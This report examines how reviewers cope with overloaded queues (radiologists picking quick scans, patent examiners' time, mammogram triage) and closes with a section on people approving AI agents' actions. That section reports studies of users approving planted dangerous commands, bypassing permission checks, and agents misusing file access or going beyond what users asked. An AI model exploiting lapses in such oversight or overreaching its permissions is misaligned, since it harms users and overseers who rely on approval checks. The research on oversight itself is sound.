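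Reviewers may also respond less to a queue than hospital staff do. A patent examiner has the same hours per application whether ten or 10,000 are waiting, so her quota probably affects her pace more than the backlog does. Mas and Moretti found that slow supermarket cashiers sped up when faster colleagues could see them, but a reviewer working alone at a screen may not feel that pressure. Reviewers are more likely to change pace where a team shares a live queue, as in emergency radiology or content moderation. Even there, a team that seems to speed up may only be taking the quick items first.

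## What happens when reviewers can choose which items to take?

Reviewers who can choose their next item often pick one that looks quick. In one study, emergency physicians did this more when they were busy. This can make a reviewer look more productive than she is while the difficult items wait. Choosing also takes time, and radiologists who read scans out of order took longer to read them.

Reviewers can choose which items to review when they take them from a shared queue, as the Indian moderators did when they left complex posts waiting. They can also choose when each has her own queue but can work through it in any order.

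### Why quick items go first

Doing quick items first can shorten the wait for most people. Suppose a 20-minute item arrived first, followed by a five-minute one and a two-minute one. If the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, she finishes them after 20, 25 and 27 minutes, or 24 on average. If she takes the quickest first, she finishes them after 2, 7 and 27 minutes, and the average falls to 12. Only the person with the long item waits longer, by seven minutes. But if new quick items keep arriving, the reviewer may never get to the long one.

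Targets that count completed items reward reviewers for choosing quick ones, whether or not this helps anyone. A reviewer who takes a 20-minute item gets credit for one item, but could have finished four five-minute items in the same time.

Pay can have the same effect. Saman Lagzi, Bernardo Quiroga and colleagues studied 115 radiologists who worked from home and picked scans from a common pool. The data covered more than 2.1 million scans from 2014 to 2017, according to Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*. Radiologists in such jobs typically earn a fixed amount for each type of scan, however long it takes. They picked up low-priority scans sooner when those scans paid well for the work involved, and higher-priority scans were then more likely to be late.

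The delays mostly affected "expedited" scans, which matter more for running the hospital than for the patient's health. For example, a patient may need a result before going home and freeing a bed. Quiroga told Imaging Technology News (2023) that the data didn't suggest radiologists were putting off medically urgent scans. He thought the likely cause of the delays was a pay scale that didn't reflect the time and effort each scan takes.

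### Radiologists who changed the order

In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) studied 2.4 million readings at a firm that randomly assigned scans to radiologists' individual queues. The firm expected radiologists to read scans in order of arrival, but many chose their own order. Ladders, a careers site, reports that 42% of radiologists did so, although the figure may be the share of readings instead. Radiologists tended to move up scans that they expected to finish quickly or that resembled the one they had just read, and they did this more as they gained experience.

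A radiologist might take a scan out of order for a reason that also makes it slow to read, so a simple comparison of reading times could mislead. Because scans were assigned at random, chance determined whether a quicker or more similar scan was waiting further down the queue. Radiologists were more likely to break the order when one was, and the researchers used these chance differences to estimate how breaking the order affected reading time.

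Choosing which items to take made radiologists slower. Health Imaging's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* reports a 13% overall increase in reading time. It also quotes the researchers' estimate that keeping to the worklist order would have saved 2,494 hours a year, which is about 1.4 full-time jobs at 1,800 hours each, and raised annual profits by 3%.

In the study's appendix, how much choosing a scan out of order hurt performance depended on which scan the radiologist chose. The table gives results for a radiologist just starting out, from the version of the analysis that measures experience by the number of scans read. It compares each scan with one of the same type that was read in order and was neither the quickest available nor similar to the previous one.

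| Scan read next | Difference in reading time |
|---|---|
| Similar to the last one, read in order | −1% |
| Similar to the last one, moved forward | +5% |
| Neither similar nor quickest, moved forward | +8% |
| Quickest available, moved forward | +14% |

When radiologists picked a quick scan out of order, it took longer than it would have in its turn, probably because they spent time looking through the list. Reading similar scans in a row cut the time by about 1% when it happened by chance, but radiologists who went looking for similar scans lost more time than they saved. A firm that wants the benefit of grouping could have its software sort the queue.

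Experienced radiologists lost less time when they moved an ordinary scan forward. The loss fell from 8% to about 5% for a radiologist who had read 100,000 scans. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would disappear only after more than 200,000 scans. These results concern speed, so they don't show whether radiologists who chose their own order read scans more or less accurately.

### Busy physicians and easier patients

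In an emergency department on the US East Coast, a nurse assesses each new patient and adds them to a shared electronic queue, from which physicians pick whom to see next. In a 2017 working paper, *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues analysed more than 90,000 visits there over two years. The published version (2020) covers six years and reaches a less favourable conclusion about the short-run benefits of picking easy patients.

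A busy physician might see easier patients only because those were the ones waiting. To account for this, the researchers reconstructed who was in the queue each time a physician picked a patient, then tested whether physicians chose differently when they already had more patients in their care. Patients arrive unpredictably, so the mix in the waiting room shouldn't depend on how many patients a particular physician has.

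In the working paper, each extra patient in a physician's care raised the odds by 18% that she would pick an easy patient next. If a physician with two patients in her care picked an easy patient next 18% of the time, she would do so about 30% of the time with six in her care.

The working paper counted this preference for easy patients as a short-run gain because those patients left sooner. But their earlier departure shows only that easy patients take less time, and somebody still had to treat the difficult ones. In the published version, physicians who favoured easy patients seemed to treat more patients per shift, but they got through less work once the researchers adjusted for patient complexity.

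Picking easy patients was also associated with worse long-run performance. In the working paper, the half of physicians with the stronger tendency to pick them took 5.6% longer per patient, after adjustment for difficulty. They also produced about 6% less billable work per patient. In the published version, physicians gained less speed from experience with easy cases than with hard ones. The researchers think difficult cases teach physicians more.

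The evidence for these long-run results is weaker than for the finding about choice, because nobody assigned physicians to favour easy patients. A slow physician may build up a long list and then pick easy patients to catch up, in which case her slowness caused the choice. The 5.6% figure is also a comparison between two groups of physicians over the same two years, so it doesn't show that anyone became slower over time.

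The paper also includes laboratory experiments on why people pick easy tasks, but these deserve little weight. The working paper attributed the choice to good feelings about finishing a task and found no support for a sense of progress as the cause, while the published version attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. Francesca Gino's three co-authors state that she was responsible for the laboratory data, that they never had the raw files for it, and that she had no part in collecting the hospital data. Their statements appear on Many Co-Authors, a site where researchers record who handled the data in papers they wrote with Gino.

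### Equal skill, unequal items

A manager who doesn't know which items each reviewer took can easily misjudge them. Suppose a quick item takes four minutes and reviewers get 1% of them wrong, while a difficult item takes 20 minutes and they get 10% wrong. Two reviewers, Ellis and Moore, are equally fast and accurate on each kind of item and work the same hours. Ellis takes mostly quick items and Moore takes many of the difficult ones she leaves, so Ellis finishes more items and has a lower error rate.

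| | Ellis | Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Quick items decided | 100 | 20 |
| Difficult items decided | 4 | 20 |
| Total decided | 104 | 40 |
| Expected wrong decisions | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Share of decisions wrong | 1.3% | 5.5% |

Ellis seems to be 2.6 times as productive as Moore and four times as accurate, although they have the same skill. Moore could halve his error rate on both kinds of item and still look twice as error-prone as Ellis. If the manager gives Ellis a bonus and sends Moore for retraining, Moore will learn to avoid difficult items, as Ellis does.

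*Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger?*, a study of trainee emergency physicians, found that those who saw more patients per hour saw less complex cases.

To judge Ellis and Moore fairly, the manager should compare their error rates on quick and difficult items separately. This will take more than one month of data, because Ellis decides only about 80 difficult items in that time, too few for a reliable comparison.

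### How hard items grow old

Now suppose Ellis and Moore share a queue that receives 140 quick items and 22 difficult ones a day. These need 1,000 minutes of work, but the two reviewers have only 960. If they always clear the quick items first, they have 400 minutes left for 20 difficult ones, and the queue grows by two difficult items a day. After 50 working days, the backlog holds 100 difficult items and no quick ones.

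If Ellis and Moore took the oldest item first instead, the same shortage would leave about 324 items waiting after 50 days, most of them quick. Everyone would wait about two days. A manager who looks only at the number of items waiting would prefer the backlog of 100 difficult ones, although both backlogs contain 2,000 minutes of work. If the reviewers also skip the two hardest items each day, nobody ever decides those, and the oldest will have waited 50 days.

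Leaving difficult items until later may also lead to worse decisions on them. *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2026) describes research by Christian Peters and Bart Dierynck on financial auditors, in which postponing hard tasks could lower the quality of the result as well as delay it. Patent examiners who saved close cases for the end of a quota period would have run the same risk.

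The closest official audit of benefit claims concerns claims selected by software rather than by reviewers. Since 2016, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a National Work Queue to rank veterans' claims and distribute them to regional offices. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) found 10,541 claims at least a year old still waiting in the central queue on 1 August 2022 (*Delays Occurred in Some Veterans’ Benefits Claims While Awaiting Decision*, 2024). Over 99% of them needed specialised teams that handle certain herbicide-related claims. VA OIG concluded that the ranking rules had unintentionally contributed to delays.

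The audit shows that taking the choice away from reviewers doesn't by itself protect unusual cases from delay. It isn't evidence that staff were picking easy claims, because these files could grow old without any claims processor avoiding them.

### What each remedy gives up

Random assignment stops reviewers from leaving difficult items to their colleagues, and makes their approval and error rates easier to compare. Reviewers can still postpone difficult items in their own queues, as the radiologists with randomly filled queues did. Random assignment can also send an item to someone who knows little about the subject. If each reviewer has a separate queue, one may sit idle while a colleague falls behind.

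Veterans' claims show some of the gains and costs of central assignment. When local offices handled their own claims, some veterans got a decision in 106 days while others waited more than 213, depending on where they lived, according to a department official at a 2017 hearing (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Exploring National Work Queue's Impact on Claims Processing*, 2018). The National Work Queue could send claims to whichever office had capacity. But it also split each claim into tasks and often gave the next task to a different person, who had to read the file again.

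The department told the hearing that the average age of pending claims had fallen from 94 to 85 days. Over roughly the same period, the backlog rose from about 76,000 claims to 101,000. Officials attributed the increase partly to more claims coming in. The average age can fall even as the number of old claims grows, so an office that wants to know whether it is neglecting hard cases should also track the age of its oldest claims.

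An oldest-first rule, like the one for US patent examiners' oldest cases, deals with this problem, but the oldest item may not be the most urgent. Radiology Business' *Simple IT tweak fuels same-day radiologist reads and clinic visits* describes software that moved scans forward at a Harvard-affiliated practice if the patient had a clinic visit within the next four hours. Radiologists had about 56% of reports ready by the appointment. Under a strict oldest-first rule, they would have had to ignore the appointments. An office could instead let reviewers take quick or urgent items first, but require that any item that has waited a set number of days be taken next.

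Employers can also let reviewers choose and give more credit for difficult items. If Ellis and Moore earned one credit for a quick item and five for a difficult one, each would earn 120 credits a day. But if a difficult item earned only four credits, Ellis would earn 116 and Moore 100. An hour of quick items would then earn 25% more than an hour of difficult ones, so reviewers would still have a reason to avoid difficult items. The US Patent Office adjusts credit by technology, but examiners can still find easy and hard applications within one technology.

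Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists* describes a radiology group where software estimates each scan's complexity and radiologists get credit in minutes. The estimate has to come before the review, because crediting the actual time spent would reward slowness. Quiroga considers it too costly to correct the pay scale for remote radiologists. He suggests that the platform hide well-paid routine scans while expedited ones are close to their deadlines, although this might prevent radiologists from reading a routine scan early when they have good reason to.

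Some freedom to choose is worth keeping when reviewers have information the software lacks, for example that a patient is getting worse or that a colleague has just decided a related claim. Atkinson and Saghafian, in *Who Should See the Patient?*, note that hospitals often let staff depart from recommended assignments so they can use their professional judgement. An employer could allow this but ask reviewers to record a reason whenever they break the order, and later check whether the items they moved forward were urgent or just quick to review.

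## What protects decision quality when there is too much to review?

The remedy with the strongest evidence is to give more attention to risky items and less to the rest. In a Swedish breast screening trial, this cut radiologists' workload by 44%, with no sign that they missed more cancers. More time per item also seems to improve decisions, but it is expensive, and the evidence comes from non-randomised research on patent examiners. The case for volume caps, extra breaks and written reasons is weaker, and some of these take time away from reviewing.

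### Fewer reviews, done longer

Suppose a reviewer receives 120 items an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If her chance of catching a bad item in t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/60)

she catches 39% of the bad ones. If she reviews only half the items, for 60 seconds each, she catches 63% of the bad items in that half and none of the others. She therefore does better with fewer reviews only if the half she looks at contains more than about 62% of all the bad items.

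If 12 of the 120 items are bad, the reviewer catches 4.7 of them on average when she reviews everything. She catches 3.8 if she reviews a random half, and 6.1 if a selection rule puts 80% of the bad items into the half she reviews.

| Share of items reviewed | Time for each | Bad items caught among those reviewed | Share of all bad items the selection must contain to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
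| All | 30 seconds | 39% | – |
| Half | 1 minute | 63% | 62% |
| A quarter | 2 minutes | 86% | 46% |
| A tenth | 5 minutes | 99% | 40% |

The rule has to be much better at picking out bad items when it selects fewer items. If it selects half the queue, it breaks even when bad items are 1.24 times as common in the selection as in the whole queue. If it selects a tenth, they need to be four times as common.

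The formula assumes that even the first second of looking helps. Suppose the reviewer needs 20 seconds to work out what she is looking at. She then catches 15% of the bad items she reviews at 30 seconds each, and 49% at 60 seconds each. Reviewing a random half of the queue at 60 seconds each catches 24% of all the bad items, so it beats reviewing everything at 30 seconds each, even without a good selection rule.

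A manager who uses a rule to select items for review needs to audit a random sample of the items it leaves out to tell how well it works. People who submit bad items may learn how to get past the rule, so it makes sense to send reviewers some apparently safe items as well.

### The Swedish mammogram trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. The MASAI trial tested software that gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this system or to standard double reading.

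Earlier results showed that AI-supported mammography cut the reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, and that false positives didn't increase.

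The final analysis covered interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

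The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval fell just below that limit. The result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish that there were fewer. Claims about fewer aggressive cancers rest on small numbers. The AI-supported group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes and the standard group had 59, a difference that chance could produce.

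The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports about 53,000 women in each group. At that size, the rates in the table imply that radiologists found about 76 more cancers with AI support, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Doctors would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the patient.

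At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the trial supports dropping the second reading for low-risk cases but is weaker evidence for leaving items unreviewed. The trial changed both the number of readers and the marks on the image, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test whether radiologists would find more cancers if they spent the saved time on the riskier mammograms.

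To copy this approach, an organisation needs a reliable risk score, and building one usually takes many past cases with known outcomes. Breast screening has such records because missed cancers tend to be discovered later. An asylum office rarely learns whether it refused the wrong person, so it would struggle to build or check a similar score.

### Doubling patent examiners' hours

In 2001 the legal scholar Mark Lemley argued that the US Patent Office was right not to examine applications more thoroughly. Few patents ever matter commercially, so he thought it cheaper to let the courts deal with bad ones when somebody sued. He guessed that doubling examiners' hours would cut both patents and litigation costs by 10%.

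Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced those guesses with estimates based on examiners' promotions. They calculated that doubling the hours would cut the number of patents by 27% and litigation by 44%. The table gives their figures for a year's applications, with future savings discounted to present value.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Cost or saving |
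|---|---|
| Staff costs at the Patent Office | $660 million cost |
| Fewer lawsuits | $491 million saving |
| Fewer challenges before the office's appeal board | $112 million saving |
| Lower fees for applicants' lawyers | $301 million saving |

The savings total $904 million, well above the cost. Without the savings on lawyers' fees, the total is $603 million, which is $57 million less than the cost. The researchers expect lower fees because applications would need about half a round less review on average. They first valued this saving at $602 million, then heavily discounted it because of doubts about the method, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*.

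The litigation savings are also uncertain, and could range from $432 million to $2.3 billion before discounting, depending on how much money is at stake in the average lawsuit. But the calculation leaves out what invalid patents cost everyone else, for example through higher prices and unnecessary licence fees. If that harm exceeds $57 million a year, which seems likely, the extra hours would be worth paying for even without any litigation savings.

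The calculation also goes beyond the range of the data. Grade 14 examiners handle 59% of applications and have an average of 16.3 hours for each. Doubling that would give them 32.6 hours, more than the 28.7 that grade 7 examiners get now. The last hours added would probably help less than the first, so the estimated fall in grants may be too large. Promotions also reduce supervision, which may explain some of the effect that the researchers attribute to time.

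Patent lawyers raised other objections. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, points out that more than 90% of patents are never litigated, commercialised or licensed. He also doubts that an examiner with twice the time would find the documents that a company can find when it spends $1 million attacking a patent. His doubt is a fair reason not to expect perfection, but an examiner can stop some bad patents without finding everything. Frakes and Wasserman say only that "we would hope that the affected patents would indeed be invalid patents".

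Quinn's point about hiring is harder to answer. The office already has trouble finding and keeping good examiners, and doubling the hours would add 7.7 million hours of work a year. That would take roughly 4,800 more examiners if each still spent 62 hours a fortnight on examination. Hiring them quickly could lower quality for several years, as rushed recruitment may have done among British asylum staff.

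### More time for drug patents

Extra review hours are more worthwhile where mistakes do more harm. Drug companies often follow the patent on an active ingredient with "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or how patients take the drug. An invalid secondary patent can keep cheaper generic versions off the market.

In their study of drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman treated success at the European Patent Office as a sign that a US patent was valid. After a promotion cut the time an examiner had for each application, the share of her secondary drug patents that also succeeded in Europe soon fell by about ten percentage points. They found no such fall for active-ingredient patents, which are easier to check because examiners can search for a chemical structure.

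Frakes and Wasserman also examined what happened after February 2010, when every examiner received two extra hours per application. In the 2020 version of the study, they report that the European success rate then rose by 9.1 points for secondary patents and hardly changed for active ingredients. A change in signing authority can't explain this result, because the extra hours didn't depend on promotion.

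The effect looks too large, though, because two hours is only about 11% more time for an examiner who had 18 hours, and the researchers' main estimates suggest that a ten-point improvement in validity takes 50% more time. The comparison uses only about a fifth of the patents in the study, and other changes at the office could have contributed to the effect. The comparison supports the view that time matters but is a poor guide to how much it matters.

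The 2020 version estimated that spending 50% more time reviewing secondary drug applications would cost about $20 million a year and save $44 million in litigation. The return is better than for patents in general because drug patents on the official list are litigated nearly 100 times as often as the typical patent. The revised version estimates that one year of more careful reviews would bring generic drugs to market earlier by a total of 16.9 years across all the drugs affected.

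Patients would gain from lower prices, but drug companies might develop fewer new medicines if they expected to lose sales sooner. The revised version therefore leaves open whether the reform would be worth it overall, whereas the first version was worded more confidently.

*What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) disputes that giving examiners more time would help much. It examined drug patents that courts had ruled on and looked closely at 142 they had invalidated. Examiners already had more time for such patents than for others, yet they often copied and pasted rejections from earlier cases, and applicants did the same with their replies.

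That doesn't prove that extra time is useless. Companies file families of nearly identical applications, and an examiner who has already found the right objection has good reason to reuse it. The study also didn't compare the same examiners with more and less time, as Frakes and Wasserman did. But it suggests that some examiners won't use extra hours to search more, and it recommends a special, more intensive process for these applications instead.

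This study's findings can also help in choosing which items to review for longer. Drug patents that ended up in court already differed from other patents during examination. For instance, their applicants fought rejections harder. But the patents that courts upheld looked much like those they invalidated. An office could therefore identify the applications where a mistake would matter most, but not predict which ones it would get wrong.

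### Limits on volume

Cytology technicians search slides of cells for signs of cancer. In the United States, federal rules allow each of them to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. That leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Without the minimum working time, a technician could rush through 100 slides in the morning and stay within the limit.

The cap goes back to newspaper reports in 1987 about laboratories where overworked technicians had missed cervical cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which led to the cap, proficiency tests, and a requirement to recheck at least 10% of the cervical slides that technicians had called normal. A fall in missed cancers after the law would therefore be weak evidence that the cap itself helped.

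The limits on disability judges' caseloads and the proposed limit on brain scans per shift are no easier to evaluate. A cap would probably prevent the most extreme haste, but there is little basis for choosing a particular number.

A cap also doesn't get the excess items reviewed. If five technicians receive 600 slides a day, the laboratory has to hire a sixth or send some slides elsewhere. A cap can also become a target if managers expect technicians to review the legal maximum.

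An organisation can sometimes reduce the number of items that arrive for review instead. Rejected US patent applicants can restart the process as often as they like, and these repeat filings made up more than 40% of the backlog. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, The Hamilton Project, 2017) proposed a limit of one per applicant. This would free time for first applications, but it could hurt inventors in fields such as biotechnology, where refining an application gradually can be useful. When the office tried to restrict repeat filings in 2007, critics questioned whether it had the legal authority.

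### Second readers, audits, breaks and written reasons

A second reader doubles the work, so adding one should be compared with giving one reader twice as long. Under the formula above, two people who each look for 30 seconds and make independent mistakes together catch 63% of bad items, the same as one person who looks for a minute. If every reader needs 20 seconds to get started, the pair catches only 28%, compared with 49% for the single reader.

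A second reader helps more when people miss different things, however long they look. A radiologist who has decided that a shadow is harmless may gain nothing from another minute, but a colleague might recognise a tumour. The benefit shrinks if both readers tend to miss the same things or if the second can see the first's decision. Two readers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of good items and one flag is enough to refuse an item, together they refuse almost 10% of them. Asking a third person to settle disagreements reduces this but adds work. The Swedish trial provides a good case for reserving second readers for the riskiest items.

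Random audits take less reviewing time. Rechecking 5% of decisions adds about 5% to reviewing time, but it directly corrects only about 5% of the mistakes. Any further benefit has to come from reviewers learning from the results or taking more care because someone may check. The experiment with students searching for rare letters suggests that feedback is worth trying, but it is weak evidence that feedback would help in a working office.

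The evidence on breaks is mostly indirect. The English mammogram readers all took breaks, so their results don't show what an additional break would do. The effect of losing review time is easier to calculate. Ten minutes off every hour leaves a reviewer with 120 items an hour only 25 seconds for each instead of 30. Her catch rate falls from 39% to 34% unless the rest makes her find faults about 20% faster. A manager who adds breaks should therefore also lower the quota, so that reviewers don't have less time for each item.

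Requiring written reasons for approvals could remove the temptation to approve just because refusing takes more work. But if writing a reason takes 10 of a reviewer's 30 seconds, she has 20 left to look, and her catch rate falls to 28%. She may also paste in the same sentence every time, as patent examiners did with their rejections and Cigna's doctors reportedly did with nurses' explanations. In a fast queue, requiring a reason for every approval would probably make decisions worse. The requirement is easier to justify for a few high-stakes approvals, if reviewers get extra time to write the reason and somebody reads it.

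Rewarding early completion, as the patent office did in 2011, and assigning items at random take up almost none of reviewers' time, but neither gives them more time to review.

### What happens to the items nobody reviews?

Once an organisation stops reviewing everything, it has to decide whether to hold the remaining items, refuse them, or approve them and keep the right to reverse the approval. If a reviewer has time for 96 careful reviews a day, leaving 304 claims unreviewed, and 5% of those 304 are bad, approving them all produces about 15 false approvals, while refusing them all produces about 289 false refusals. Refusing them does less harm only if a false approval is more than 19 times as bad as a false refusal. Holding the claims avoids both kinds of mistake for now, but the backlog keeps growing.

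A right to appeal reduces the harm of automatic refusal only for people who use it. Cigna expected people to appeal 5% of its bulk refusals. At that rate, about 14 of the 289 people with good claims would appeal, and the other 275 would still be refused even if every appeal succeeded.

Approval with a right of reversal depends on someone noticing the mistake and being able to undo it. Lemley's argument for relying on the courts is an example, since a company harmed by a bad patent can challenge it. But even a drug patent that a court eventually strikes down can keep a cheaper generic off the market for years. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the patents that drug companies submit without checking whether they belong on the list. If a generic manufacturer challenges one and the owner sues within 45 days, the agency generally can't approve the generic for up to 30 months while the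 case continues.

Holding an item makes most sense when nobody could reverse a mistaken approval. A court can't undo a police search, whereas a platform can still take down a video it should have removed earlier, although some people will already have seen it. Held items still need a time limit, because an applicant who never gets an answer is in much the same position as one who was refused, except that she has no decision to appeal.

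## What happens when people must approve the actions of AI agents?

People approve almost everything that AI agents ask permission to do. In one test, 1,053 paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted among their agent's requests. It is less clear how much of this comes from the number of requests rather than from trust in the agent or prompts that leave out what people need to know.

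### What users see and how often they approve

When an agent pauses for permission, an approval prompt shows the proposed action, and the user accepts or declines it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks in its manual mode before it runs a command or changes a file. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later page, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference doesn't show that users have become more careless.

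A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern routine commands that deserve approval. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a task. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, so they may have good reason to reject plans more often.

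The approval rate also leaves out actions that users are never asked to approve. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Dangerous commands in a test

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused.

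This is much better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of those commands. But they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

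Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have grown tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing so many. Evidence for decision fatigue in other work is weak, so the second explanation seems at least as likely. The drop could also come from differences between testers, because someone who approves everything quickly gets through more prompts than someone who reads them. Anthropic could rule this out by giving every tester the same number of prompts and choosing at random where the dangerous one appears.

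### Do users know what they are approving?

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what the action will do. For instance, a short command may start a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

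User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little to make an informed choice (a few cases involved both). The researchers think people turn prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session, so too many prompts may have led to the 80 automatic approvals. These aren't examples of hurried review, though, because nobody reviewed the actions.

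These counts can't show how often review fails. People have little reason to report an approval prompt that helped them stop a mistake, and many failures never become public. Only 158 of the reports described confirmed harm; the rest described attacks or weaknesses that could cause harm.

An experiment gives better evidence that clearer prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows the agent built it from the raw invoices.

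Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The above, plus its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, plus the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

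Volunteers with more information became better at telling good items from bad ones, not just more suspicious. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.3 (top row) to 1.8 (bottom row). Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Rearranging them lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise, so it may have made no difference. The study was small, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

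The better displays took about twice as long to use. If ten agents each ask a question every five minutes, their supervisor gets 120 requests an hour. At 16 seconds each, these take 32 minutes. At 33 seconds each, they take 66 minutes, so she can't keep up even if she does nothing else.

### Would fewer requests lead to better reviews?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that asking people for more approvals can make an agent less safe. If the software allows an action without asking, no reviewer can catch a mistake in it. But each extra request uses up the reviewer's attention, so she may miss a dangerous action that she would have caught when fresh.

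Turan tested this on 125 agent actions with a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ earlier reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests she can handle before her attention slips. With C at 25, she catches every dangerous action among her first 25 requests, but only one in five after 65. When the software asked her about 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about all of them, 57% did.

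No real person took part, and Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A real reviewer would catch well below 100% of dangerous actions even at the start, but the argument doesn't depend on a perfect start. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If an agent asks about all 200 of its actions, and ten dangerous ones are scattered at random, she catches 0.8 of them on average. If software picks out 40 actions for her to review, including eight of the dangerous ones, she catches 1.4 on average. She misses most of the dangerous actions either way. The comparison also assumes that the number of prompts caused the testers' decline, which the test didn't establish.

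An experiment with real people gives less support for cutting approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately, another relied on automatic review, and a third wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

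The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who wrote them blocked overreaching actions 20 percentage points less often (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) than people who approved each action separately. The rules let few of these actions through automatically. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

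Yan compared designs that differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't show that seeing fewer prompts made people worse at judging them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and users who had just written rules might have assumed that their rules covered the risk. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will review prompts better just because there are fewer of them. A cleaner experiment would show people the same dangerous requests in the same format and vary only the number of harmless ones shown with them.

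### Twice as much code to review

People also review agents' finished work. In software companies, a developer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague checks before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer.

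By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Software reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

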